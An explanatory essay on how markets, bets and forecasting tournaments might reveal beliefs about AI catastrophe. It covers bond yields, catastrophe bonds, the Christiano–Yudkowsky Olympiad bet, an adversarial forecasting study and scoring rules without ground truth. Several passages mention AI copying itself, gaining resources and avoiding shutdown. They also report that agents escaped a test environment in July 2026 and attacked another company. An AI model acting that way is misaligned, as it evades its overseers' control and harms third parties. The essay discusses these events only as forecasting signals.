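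*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how bond yields moved when companies released new AI models. The first version covered major releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds typically fell around a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, a fall means that investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes, such as extinction, have become less likely. The July 2026 version covers 30 releases from four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. It finds the same pattern, with the falls concentrated around releases that a crowd of forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

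If they are, the simple theory wrongly predicts that good news about AI progress raises yields. Maresca's newer model predicts a fall. Investors may also have reacted to something else about the releases, such as the prospect of lower inflation or fewer jobs. Bond traders seem to notice AI, but their reactions can't show how likely they think a catastrophe is until economists agree on whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates.

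### Prices from July to October 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a small test of Cowen's second claim, that prices fall when people become worried. The incidents were much milder than the "great worry and catastrophe" he has in mind, so calm markets would not refute his claim.

On 24 August, nearly five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the VIX closed at 15.85, up 4.76% on the day (Kass 2026, *Monday's After-Hours Advancers and Decliners*). The VIX measures how much movement in the S&P 500 option prices imply over the next 30 days. A level of 15.85 corresponds to a typical monthly move of about 4.6% up or down. Traders were not paying much for protection against a crash, so puts of the kind Cowen recommends were probably fairly cheap.

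*AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the worst month for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index since March 2025. The month ended with a one-day fall of 2.9%. Trading in puts on CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and has borrowed heavily, reached a record. Some of the most popular puts would pay if its shares, then at about $55, fell below $35 by 2028. The cost of insuring the debts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle against default rose to its highest since 2021.

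These investors were buying the kind of protection Cowen recommends, but against a different risk. The Journal attributes the demand to disappointing results at AI companies and the scale of their borrowing, and doesn't mention the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks. Cowen, writing in The Free Press, treated the loss as the latest scare about an AI bubble and didn't find it particularly worrying.

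On one Thursday in early October, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.4% and one that tracks chip makers fell 3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Trump Will ‘Pull Out All The Stops’ For AI*. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, warned of "accounting and market carnage" if AI fails to deliver. A pessimist who owned puts on AI shares that month could have profited because investors feared that AI was too weak to pay for itself. The pessimist could have spent the profit on safety research, but it would not have been evidence for their view of AI.

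Cyber-security shares rose, as a pessimist about AI would expect. But CrowdStrike's six-month rise began well before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, so the break-in can't explain all of it, and AI companies had given investors other reasons to expect more hacking. A boom, heavy borrowing, company results and several alarming incidents all came in the same few months, so nobody can work out from these prices how much the incidents contributed.

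None of the index movements came close to the 30% fall needed for the put with a strike of 70 to pay out. Anyone who bought one the day after OpenAI's disclosure was still waiting for a payout in October, despite a widely reported warning step and a surge in public worry.

### Insurance and bonds with a defined trigger

A put on an index pays when the index falls for any reason, and doesn't pay if a disaster happens without the index falling. Contracts that name the event avoid both problems. The Economist's column suggests an existing one, credit-default swaps on the debt of regional banks, because small banks may be especially vulnerable to AI-enabled hacking and fraud. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. The trigger is well defined, but the swap pays whether the bank fails because of hackers or bad property loans.

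Insurance could be more exact, if insurers were willing to sell it. Besides mentioning the template that excludes damage by generative AI, the column reports that data centres have trouble insuring even their physical risks. A few start-ups are trying to fill the gap, but they are tiny compared with the need. The column attributes the problem to uncertainty, which, unlike risk, people can't measure. Insurers can price hurricane cover using records of many past hurricanes, but no such records exist for AI disasters, so neither the insurer nor the customer knows what a fair premium would be.

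Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass rare, enormous losses on to investors. Suppose investors put $100 million into a trust, which holds it in safe government debt. An insurer pays them 6% a year on top of the interest. If a defined event happens within three years, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude near a certain city, the insurer gets the $100 million. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back. The investors break even if the probability of the event is about 6% a year. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to rely on anyone's ability to pay after the disaster. The bond is therefore safer for the insurer than a promise from a bank, and much safer than Colbourn's promise is for Caplan.

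The same structure could in principle cover AI. Strange Loop Canon describes an "AI doom swap" that resembles a catastrophe bond with no end date, and imagines dividing the risk into layers, with misuse of AI in the first, biological disasters in the second and the collapse of society in the last. The first layer could probably pay out in time to be useful. The last would have the usual problem that the government debt held in trust to back it would be worth little after the government collapsed.

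The bond's trigger is hard to write. Instruments record an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, but "a disaster caused by AI" has no such measure, and investors who stood to lose $100 million would have every reason to dispute the cause. One solution is to leave AI out of the terms. Cowen imagines pessimists dismissing $100 billion in added cyber costs as too mundane to worry about. That sum is only about 0.3% of annual US output, so it might hardly move the stock index, and a put would then pay nothing. A bond with a trigger of $100 billion in cyber losses would pay in full, whether or not the attackers had used AI. It would also pay after an unusually bad year of ordinary crime, so its price would have to cover that risk.

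Insurers often need months to add up the claims after a large disaster, so a pessimist who expects events to move quickly might want a cruder trigger than total losses, one that someone can check at once, such as the failure of a national payment system for more than three days.

Even with good terms, somebody has to sell the protection. Banks have been wary of taking the other side of very large bets since 2008, when some lost heavily on risky mortgages, according to Mint. Investors in a catastrophe bond could lose everything they put in, and they would charge extra because they don't know the odds. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance ranged from 0.5% to 5%, investors might insist on a premium near 5%, and a pessimist who put it at 3% would find the bond overpriced. The contract also costs so much to draw up that it makes sense only for customers with millions of dollars, not for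 someone spending the $5,000 or $10,000 a year that Cowen recommends.

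## Betting on intermediate signals

Two people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can bet with each other, without an exchange or insurer, on something they can check within a few years, such as whether an AI system passes an exam, a law is enacted, or an accident kills a given number of people. The winner can collect because society is still functioning when the bet is settled. But the two people need some reason to think that the exam, law or accident is evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

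An intermediate signal is any observable result, harmful or not, that people use as evidence about a later catastrophe. A signal is diagnostic if it is much more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't.

### How far a signal should move two people

Take a pessimist whose p(doom) is 60% and an optimist whose p(doom) is 2%. Suppose they are considering a bet on whether AI will write most new software by 2030, and they agree that this has a probability of 0.9 if doom is coming and 0.7 if it isn't. The pessimist's chance of seeing it is

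0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82,

and the optimist's is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.70.

After seeing the signal, each should update their probability of doom using Bayes' rule. This means dividing the probability they gave to the signal and doom together by the total probability they gave to the signal. Neither moves much, with the pessimist ending up at 0.54 / 0.82, or about 66%, and the optimist at 0.018 / 0.704, or about 2.6%.

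A more alarming signal might be an AI system that copies itself onto outside computers and survives there for a month. Suppose the bettors give that a probability of 0.5 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.05 if it isn't.

| | Software signal (0.9 against 0.7) | Self-copying signal (0.5 against 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's chance of seeing it | 82% | 32% |
| Optimist's chance of seeing it | 70% | 6% |
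| Pessimist's p(doom) if it appears | 66% | 94% |
| Optimist's p(doom) if it appears | 2.6% | 17% |
| Pessimist's p(doom) if it doesn't | 33% | 44% |
| Optimist's p(doom) if it doesn't | 0.7% | 1.1% |

A contract that pays $1 if the software signal appears would sell for between 70 and 82 cents. At 76 cents, each side expects to gain about 6 cents. If a contract on the self-copying signal sells for 19 cents, each side expects to gain about 13 cents, and the result would change their beliefs far more than the result of the software contract would.

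The room for a bet on a signal depends on the difference between its probability if doom is coming and its probability if it isn't. How much seeing the signal should change the bettors' beliefs depends on the ratio of those probabilities. A useful signal needs both to be large. An event with a probability of 0.9% if doom is coming and 0.1% if it isn't would be very strong evidence, but the pessimist would expect it about 0.6% of the time and the optimist about 0.1% of the time, so they could bet on it for decades without learning anything.

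Even the self-copying signal moves the two forecasts further apart, from 58 percentage points to 77. The pessimist began at odds of 3:2 and the optimist at 1:49, so the pessimist's odds were about 73 times the optimist's. The signal multiplies both by 10, so that ratio doesn't change. The two forecasts would converge only if such signals kept coming. A second independent one would take the optimist to 67% and the pessimist to 99%.

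All this assumes the bettors agree on how likely the signal is if catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if not, but people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe usually disagree about that too.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of five metals

The best-known bet on an intermediate signal was about overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find more resources or invent substitutes. He reasoned that if the world was running out of raw materials, their prices should rise. In 1980 he offered to bet that they wouldn't, and let his opponent choose the materials and the date.

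Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted. On 29 September 1980 they bought, on paper, $200 each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

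Simon was right about the metals, but he also chose a good moment. Commodity prices were high in 1980 after a decade of oil shocks. Tin fell especially far because a group of governments that had been propping up its price ran out of money in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham noted that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

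The reruns give a rough idea of how well metal prices signal a coming collapse. Prices rose in about 60% of decades, even though no global collapse followed any of them. Suppose they rise in 90% of the decades that lead up to a collapse. A pessimist who began with a 60% probability of collapse should then move to 69% if prices rise and to 27% if they fall. On these assumptions, Ehrlich's defeat was fairly strong evidence against him, and a victory would have been weak evidence in his favour. If prices rise in only 75% of the decades before a collapse, his defeat should have moved the same pessimist only to about 48%.

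Ehrlich denied that the result meant anything. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. This is a good description of a signal that isn't diagnostic, since the man would be comfortable at the tenth floor whatever was at the bottom. But Ehrlich's side had picked the metals and the period. If they thought metals were just as likely to be cheap on the way to disaster as otherwise, they had no reason to take the bet.

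In 1995 Simon offered to bet again, this time on any trend in human welfare. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied by offering to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends. They predicted, among other things, that by 2004 the world would be warmer, the air would contain more carbon dioxide, there would be less cropland per person and more people would die of AIDS. Simon declined, saying that he was offering to bet on how well athletes would perform at the next Olympics, while Ehrlich wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

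Both sides would have won their preferred bets on the main items. The world got warmer, carbon dioxide and AIDS deaths rose, and life expectancy also rose. Simon could expect carbon dioxide to rise without believing that people would be worse off, so a bet on it, like a bet on the software signal, would have been on something both sides thought likely. His refusal was reasonable, but it meant that he only accepted bets on the kind of measure that had been improving for a century.

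### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar problem in late 2021, when they tried to turn their disagreement about takeoff speed into a bet. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right about a gradual takeoff, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, or the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends.

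Christiano rejected the first two. He didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would have to deal with the dangers of AI well before anyone spent $10 trillion on a training run. He was willing to bet on growth, because he saw a more than 25% chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But he found the bet unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was so close to ending that there wasn't time for four such years. It had the usual problem of a bet on doom, which is that the pessimist is paid just before the money becomes useless. Christiano also remarked that events rarely refute a worldview and more often weaken it slightly.

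Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a clear disagreement about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a difficult yearly contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky could have paid Christiano 12 cents for a contract worth $1 if an AI reached that score, and each would have expected to gain at least 4 cents.

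The stake was credibility. In early 2022 Christiano wrote that if an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would deserve one "bit" of credit, meaning that an observer should double the odds that Yudkowsky's way of thinking was the better one. The doubling follows from their forecasts, since Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Christiano would also raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

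In 2024, a Google DeepMind system finished one point short of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Both solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, which was the hardest. That result was consistent with a separate forecast by Christiano, who had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

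After an AI won gold, an observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have moved only to about 52% for Christiano, because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. The bet could therefore provide much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than for Christiano's.

The bet settled much less about catastrophe. Suppose someone puts p(doom) at 60% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one. If they follow Christiano and raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, their p(doom) rises from 32% to 40%. That is a sizeable change for one contest, but it took nearly four years and a result that one side had thought very unlikely. It also assumes that a medal in mathematics is evidence about the speed of takeoff, which an optimist who expects brilliant and harmless AI need not accept.

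### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to find better signals systematically. In a tournament it had run the year before, four months of discussion changed neither the specialists' nor the generalists' forecasts much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Critics suggested that the two sides hadn't understood each other. So the Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks arguing about AI and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers were expected to change each side's p(doom) the most. The answer to a crux might bring the two sides closer or push them further apart.

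*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the design. Eleven participants were pessimists, mostly AI safety researchers and people who work on AI forecasting. The other eleven were optimists, nine of them superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Institute called the groups "concerned" and "skeptical", and some of the skeptics thought even a 1% risk was high. The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's view.

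The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. The pessimists' median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the optimists' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

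Meanwhile, they collected about 250 ideas for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. The participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the best ones and spent about an hour on each of four longer questions. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The Institute then calculated the chance of catastrophe their forecasts implied if the answer was "no". The table gives the medians for some of these questions.

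| Question | Chance of "yes": pessimists | Chance of "yes": optimists | Pessimists' p(doom) after "yes" / "no" | Optimists' p(doom) after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
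| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve listed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 20% / 23% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
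| World output grows more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in one row can come from different people and needn't fit together under Bayes' rule.

The crux in the first row, which would do most to bring the two sides together, asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues formed all 121 possible pairs of one pessimist and one optimist, and this question was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of them, far more than any other question.

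For a typical pair, though, it would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for a pessimist, Yael, whose p(doom) was 22.9%, and an optimist, Blake, whose p(doom) was 0.2%. Yael thought a positive finding was 31.5% likely and would move to 30.5% with one or 19.4% without one. Blake thought it was 15% likely and would move to 0.22% or 0.196%. A positive finding would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Weighted by how likely the two thought each result was, and on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the gap would shrink to about 21.5 points.

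By Bayes' rule, Yael's forecasts imply about a 42% chance that evaluators would report such a finding if a catastrophe was coming and a 28% chance if it wasn't. Blake's imply 16.5% and 15%. So for this pair, the best question that 22 people found for closing the gap was about as weak as the software signal. Some other optimists gave it more weight. The median optimist would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but thought such a finding only 1% likely.

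The low starting point explains part of this. Someone who puts p(doom) at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because the average of their future estimates has to equal their present one. An optimist like this must therefore think that the answer to any given question is unlikely to alarm them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* makes the related argument that if a single question could be expected to close much of the gap between the two groups, the gap would probably be smaller already.

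The question might also be hard to settle. One reader asked whether an AI would count as avoiding deactivation if it ran several copies that could restart one another, or whether it would have to break into other people's secured computers, which is much harder. The incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, raise the same difficulty because the question also requires that AI can copy itself and avoid deactivation.

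Most publicly debated subjects were poor cruxes. Six questions, including the one on US growth, had no effect on the p(doom) of the median member of either group. The optimists gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, compared with the pessimists' 10%, but a solution would have left the optimists' own p(doom) almost unchanged.

Explosive growth would make an excellent bet, because the pessimists gave it a 43% chance and the optimists 2%, but the participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought that growth above 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that an economy can't grow that fast unless people have learned to control very powerful AI, and others that such powerful AI would be dangerous in itself.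 The $300,000 bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's will settle who was right about growth, but judging by these answers, the result will provide almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

Each group expected to update most on the views of people like themselves. The pessimists' most informative question for 2030 was whether alignment researchers would halve their p(doom), and the optimists' was whether superforecasters would raise theirs to 5%. The median optimist would not update at all on the alignment researchers' views. Across all the pairs, the Institute found that the alignment-researcher question widened the expected gap by about 10%. The participants probably saw a change of mind among people they trusted as evidence that something important had happened, and did not plan simply to copy them.

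Much of the disagreement was about events after 2030, which a bet that settles by then can't resolve. Both groups thought AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (a median of 88% for the pessimists and 90% for the optimists). But the pessimists expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, while the optimists expected this in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the pessimists and 30% for the optimists, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. An optimist who expects trouble centuries from now has no reason to be reassured or alarmed by most of what happens before 2030.

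These forecasts are also shaky. The groups were small, the pessimists came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and few people have tested whether anyone can reliably forecast how an event would change their views. The participants gave some evidence that they can't. Pessimists often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but three of the six who lowered their estimates during the eight weeks said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

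### Betting on protective laws

Lermen, who argued that advance payment gains the pessimist nothing, has proposed betting on laws instead. His examples include a federal moratorium on new data centres with export controls, an agreement between the US and China on the most advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. A pessimist should bet that the law will pass, because the pessimist is then more likely to survive to use the winnings. If the law doesn't pass, the pessimist loses money that would probably have been of little use.

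The size of this advantage depends on how dangerous the pessimist thinks the world is. Consider a contract that pays $1 if countries agree to a six-month pause in AI development. Let P be the chance of a pause, and let a and b be the pessimist's chances of living to spend the money with a pause and without one. The most the pessimist should pay is

P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b).

If P is 5%, the median among the Institute's pessimists, and the chance of survival is 80% with a pause and 40% without, this comes to 9.5 cents. The pessimist could pay nearly twice the 5 cents that the probability of a pause alone would justify. The median optimist thought a pause was 3% likely and would sell at 9.5 cents.

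But the same pessimists put p(doom) at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. Survival chances of 91% and 78% give a maximum price of 5.8 cents, hardly more than 5. Those estimates also cover the whole period to 2100, and most people would spend their winnings long before then, so the real advantage would be even smaller. Lermen's bet suits people who are nearly certain that the world will end soon without the law. They are also the people least able to use advance payment.

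Commenters raised other difficulties. If the pessimist wants the money for safety work, it may be most useful when a moderately good law passes or narrowly fails. After an excellent law there would be less left to do, and if no law came close there might be no hope. If good laws led to an AI that served all of humanity, money might matter little to anyone. One commenter noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium also gives whoever bets against it a $100 incentive to block it. That is trivial compared with what companies spend on lobbying, but it would matter if the stakes were large.

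Lermen points out that anyone with a view on whether Congress will act can take the other side of the bet, even someone who isn't optimistic about AI. This makes a partner much easier to find than for an advance payment, but it also makes the bet weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. A trader who sells at 8 cents may simply know more about Congress, and may even share the pessimist's fears. Another commenter pointed out that pessimists who pay extra for money in safer futures would push the market price above the law's real chance of passing, making the price a poor forecast.

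AI regulation is also an ambiguous signal of danger. Rosenberg and colleagues note that it might reduce the risk, but that a government might have passed it only because AI had become alarming. All of their pessimists thought that US adoption of at least four of the twelve listed policies would lower the risk. The median optimist wouldn't change their estimate, so the expected gap between the groups grew by about 7%.

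### Harm thresholds

Bets on harm are closer to what the two sides disagree about. Under Lermen's post, one reader offered to bet that AI would cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. If that is an annual rate, it means about 100 deaths worldwide. A few bad accidents with self-driving vehicles could cause that many. Most optimists would expect this too, so the threshold has the same weakness as the carbon dioxide measure Ehrlich proposed.

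The Institute's threshold of 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days is much higher. If a contract paying $1 cost 10 cents, the median pessimist and the median optimist would each expect to gain 7 cents, slightly more than on the software signal and about half as much as on the self-copying one. The event would raise the pessimists' p(doom) to 32%, and the optimists' from 0.10% to 0.25%. The optimists would therefore conclude that they had been wrong about AI accidents by 2030, but their worry about extinction would barely change.

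The $10 billion threshold weakens the signal. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies alone $5.4 billion. A similar mistake by an AI system managing software updates could cause more than $10 billion in damage without killing anyone, even if the AI had no goals of its own. An ordinary fault is less likely to kill 10,000 people. Bettors who care about AI catastrophe would do better to drop the dollar threshold and keep the death threshold, although a "yes" would then be less likely, which leaves less room for a bet.

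Someone also has to decide whether AI caused the harm. For its main question on catastrophe by 2100, the Institute named a panel in advance and required more than 80% of its members to agree that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. The same rule could work for a harm bet, and it would help with the dispute over an engineered pandemic, where the AI's contribution is less obvious than the virus. Because the rule is hard to satisfy, a pessimist should want better odds.

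Another Institute question required the harm to grow. An AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, AI would have to kill at least 100,000 people or cause $10 billion of damage, again within three days. The second condition rules out one-off accidents and cases where society learns from the first disaster and prevents a larger one. In the longer exercise, the median optimist's p(doom) would rise thirteenfold to 1.3% if this happened, more than for any other event in the table. But the median optimist gave it a 0.25% chance and the median pessimist 5%, so if they bet at 2 or 3 cents on the dollar, the optimist would usually just keep those few cents.

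### Warnings that lower the risk

The pessimists answered the question about growing harm twice. When they spent ten minutes on it, their median p(doom) if such harm occurred was 37%, far above their starting estimate. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their estimate if such harm didn't occur. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat the change as a sign that the forecasts are fragile. But it can also be reasonable, because a disaster with 100,000 deaths is evidence that AI is dangerous and also gives governments a reason to act. Some pessimists reasoned similarly that if evaluators caught an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the testing had at least worked.

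Suppose the two bettors from the start of this section see the self-copying signal, and p(doom) now means the chance of doom if nobody reacts. The pessimist goes from 60% to 94% and the optimist from 2% to 17%. If both expect governments to respond to the alarm and prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, their estimates fall to 47% and 8.5%. The pessimist wins the bet but ends up less worried than before, and the optimist ends up more worried. They are now 38 points apart instead of 58.

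If two bettors disagree about how companies and governments will respond to a warning, the same warning can push their estimates in opposite directions. A pessimist who thinks companies will carry on regardless stays at 94%. An optimist who trusts governments to prevent 95% of such catastrophes ends below 1%, lower than before the warning. Neither could then use the bet to show that the other was wrong about doom, unless they had agreed beforehand how far the result would change their estimates, as Christiano did for the Olympiad.

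## Scoring forecasts that no one can check

Much of the disagreement in the Institute's study of cruxes was about events after 2030, too late for most bets. Waiting for the outcome doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Organisers can then pay the forecasters within weeks, however distant the event.

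### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with good records, dividing them into two independent teams and asking each person to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. Closer predictions would win bigger prizes.

Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each forecaster gets $100 minus the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median, with a minimum of $0. The first team answers 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, and the second team's median is 5%. The person who said 4% is one point off and gets $99. The person who said 1% is four points off and gets $84, and the person who said 20% is fifteen points off and gets nothing.

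The second team is playing the same game, so everyone is guessing other people's guesses. The hope is that people who expect skilled rivals to work hard on a question will look for the best answer themselves. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten post, calls the most accurate answer a stable Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose without consulting one another because each expects the others to choose it.

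Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who switches alone loses the prize, and the organiser doesn't know which number came from the serious modelling.

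The lazy answers are no longer stable if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and the prize is worth the effort. All three must also believe that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer. That belief is plausible for many questions about pandemics but much less plausible for AI, where people have worked hard for years and reached very different estimates.

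Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters might also hide what they believe. A pessimist who believes 12%, but expects the other team's median to be 2%, would get nothing for the honest answer in the example above and $100 for saying 2%. They propose recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects the others to be biased. This won't reassure a pessimist who thinks that a good record on elections and economic growth is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

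Someone with private information has a similar reason to ignore it, since the other team may not have it. The remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

In one experiment, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that had neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. Hindsight is a weaker check, though, because nobody can count the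 deaths a policy prevented.

The policy study does show an advantage of reciprocal scoring over betting. Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when many are dying, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives could still expect more deaths with an order than without one. Because reciprocal scoring needs no outcome, the organisers can ask forecasters to assume that a government adopts the policy immediately, even if it never would, and compare their answers with the forecast without the policy.

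### Markets that close at random

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that uses its own last forecast in place of the outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some evidence of their own, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, say 10%, so nobody knows who will be last.
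3. When it closes, most of the forecasters receive or owe money according to how much their report improved on the one before it, judged by the last report.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

If the last report is r, a report of q scores

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

In an ordinary market that used this rule, r would be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's payment is the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. Suppose the organisers pay $1,000 per point of score, the previous report was 5%, and the forecaster says 10%. If the last report is 12%, the forecaster's report scores −0.369 and the previous one scores −0.405, so the forecaster receives about $36. If the last report is 4%, the forecaster owes about $24.

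Anyone who repeats the previous number gets nothing, so a crowd can't make money by settling on a lazy answer, as Anna, Bob and Charlie could. The random closing and the flat fee deal with a different kind of cheating, in which a forecaster reports a false number to mislead later forecasters and pull the last report towards it. One false report will hardly affect the last one if many people with evidence of their own report in between. Too few people come after the final forecasters for this to work, so the organisers pay those forecasters a flat fee instead of scoring them. Because the closing is random, they don't know that they are near the end, so they still have a reason to be careful.

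Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster who expects everyone else to report honestly does best by reporting honestly too. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about one another. They must also start from the same beliefs, so that they would agree if they had the same evidence. Each must have separate evidence, and there must be enough informed forecasters. The usual proofs that people report honestly in ordinary prediction markets rely on most of the same conditions.

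For AI catastrophe, the requirement that people start from the same beliefs is the hardest to meet. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs, and who all know one another's current estimates, can't rationally keep disagreeing. Participants in the crux study still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion. Suppose half of the forecasters in a market believe 20% and half believe 0.1%, roughly where the two groups in that study ended, and neither half learns anything from the other. If everyone else is honest, the last report is equally likely to be either number, so a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting about 10% instead of their own estimate.

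People's evidence about AI isn't very independent either. Most of them have read the same arguments, so the twentieth report based on those arguments adds little information.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is sceptical of markets that settle without an outcome, because nothing supports their prices and they are a bubble. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, which turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the market to settle on those results, so their success is no evidence that markets work without an outcome.

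The bubble objection is weaker against Srinivasan and colleagues' design, because later forecasters bring new evidence that can correct the price. But the researchers' case for the design rests on proofs, and they say the few experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

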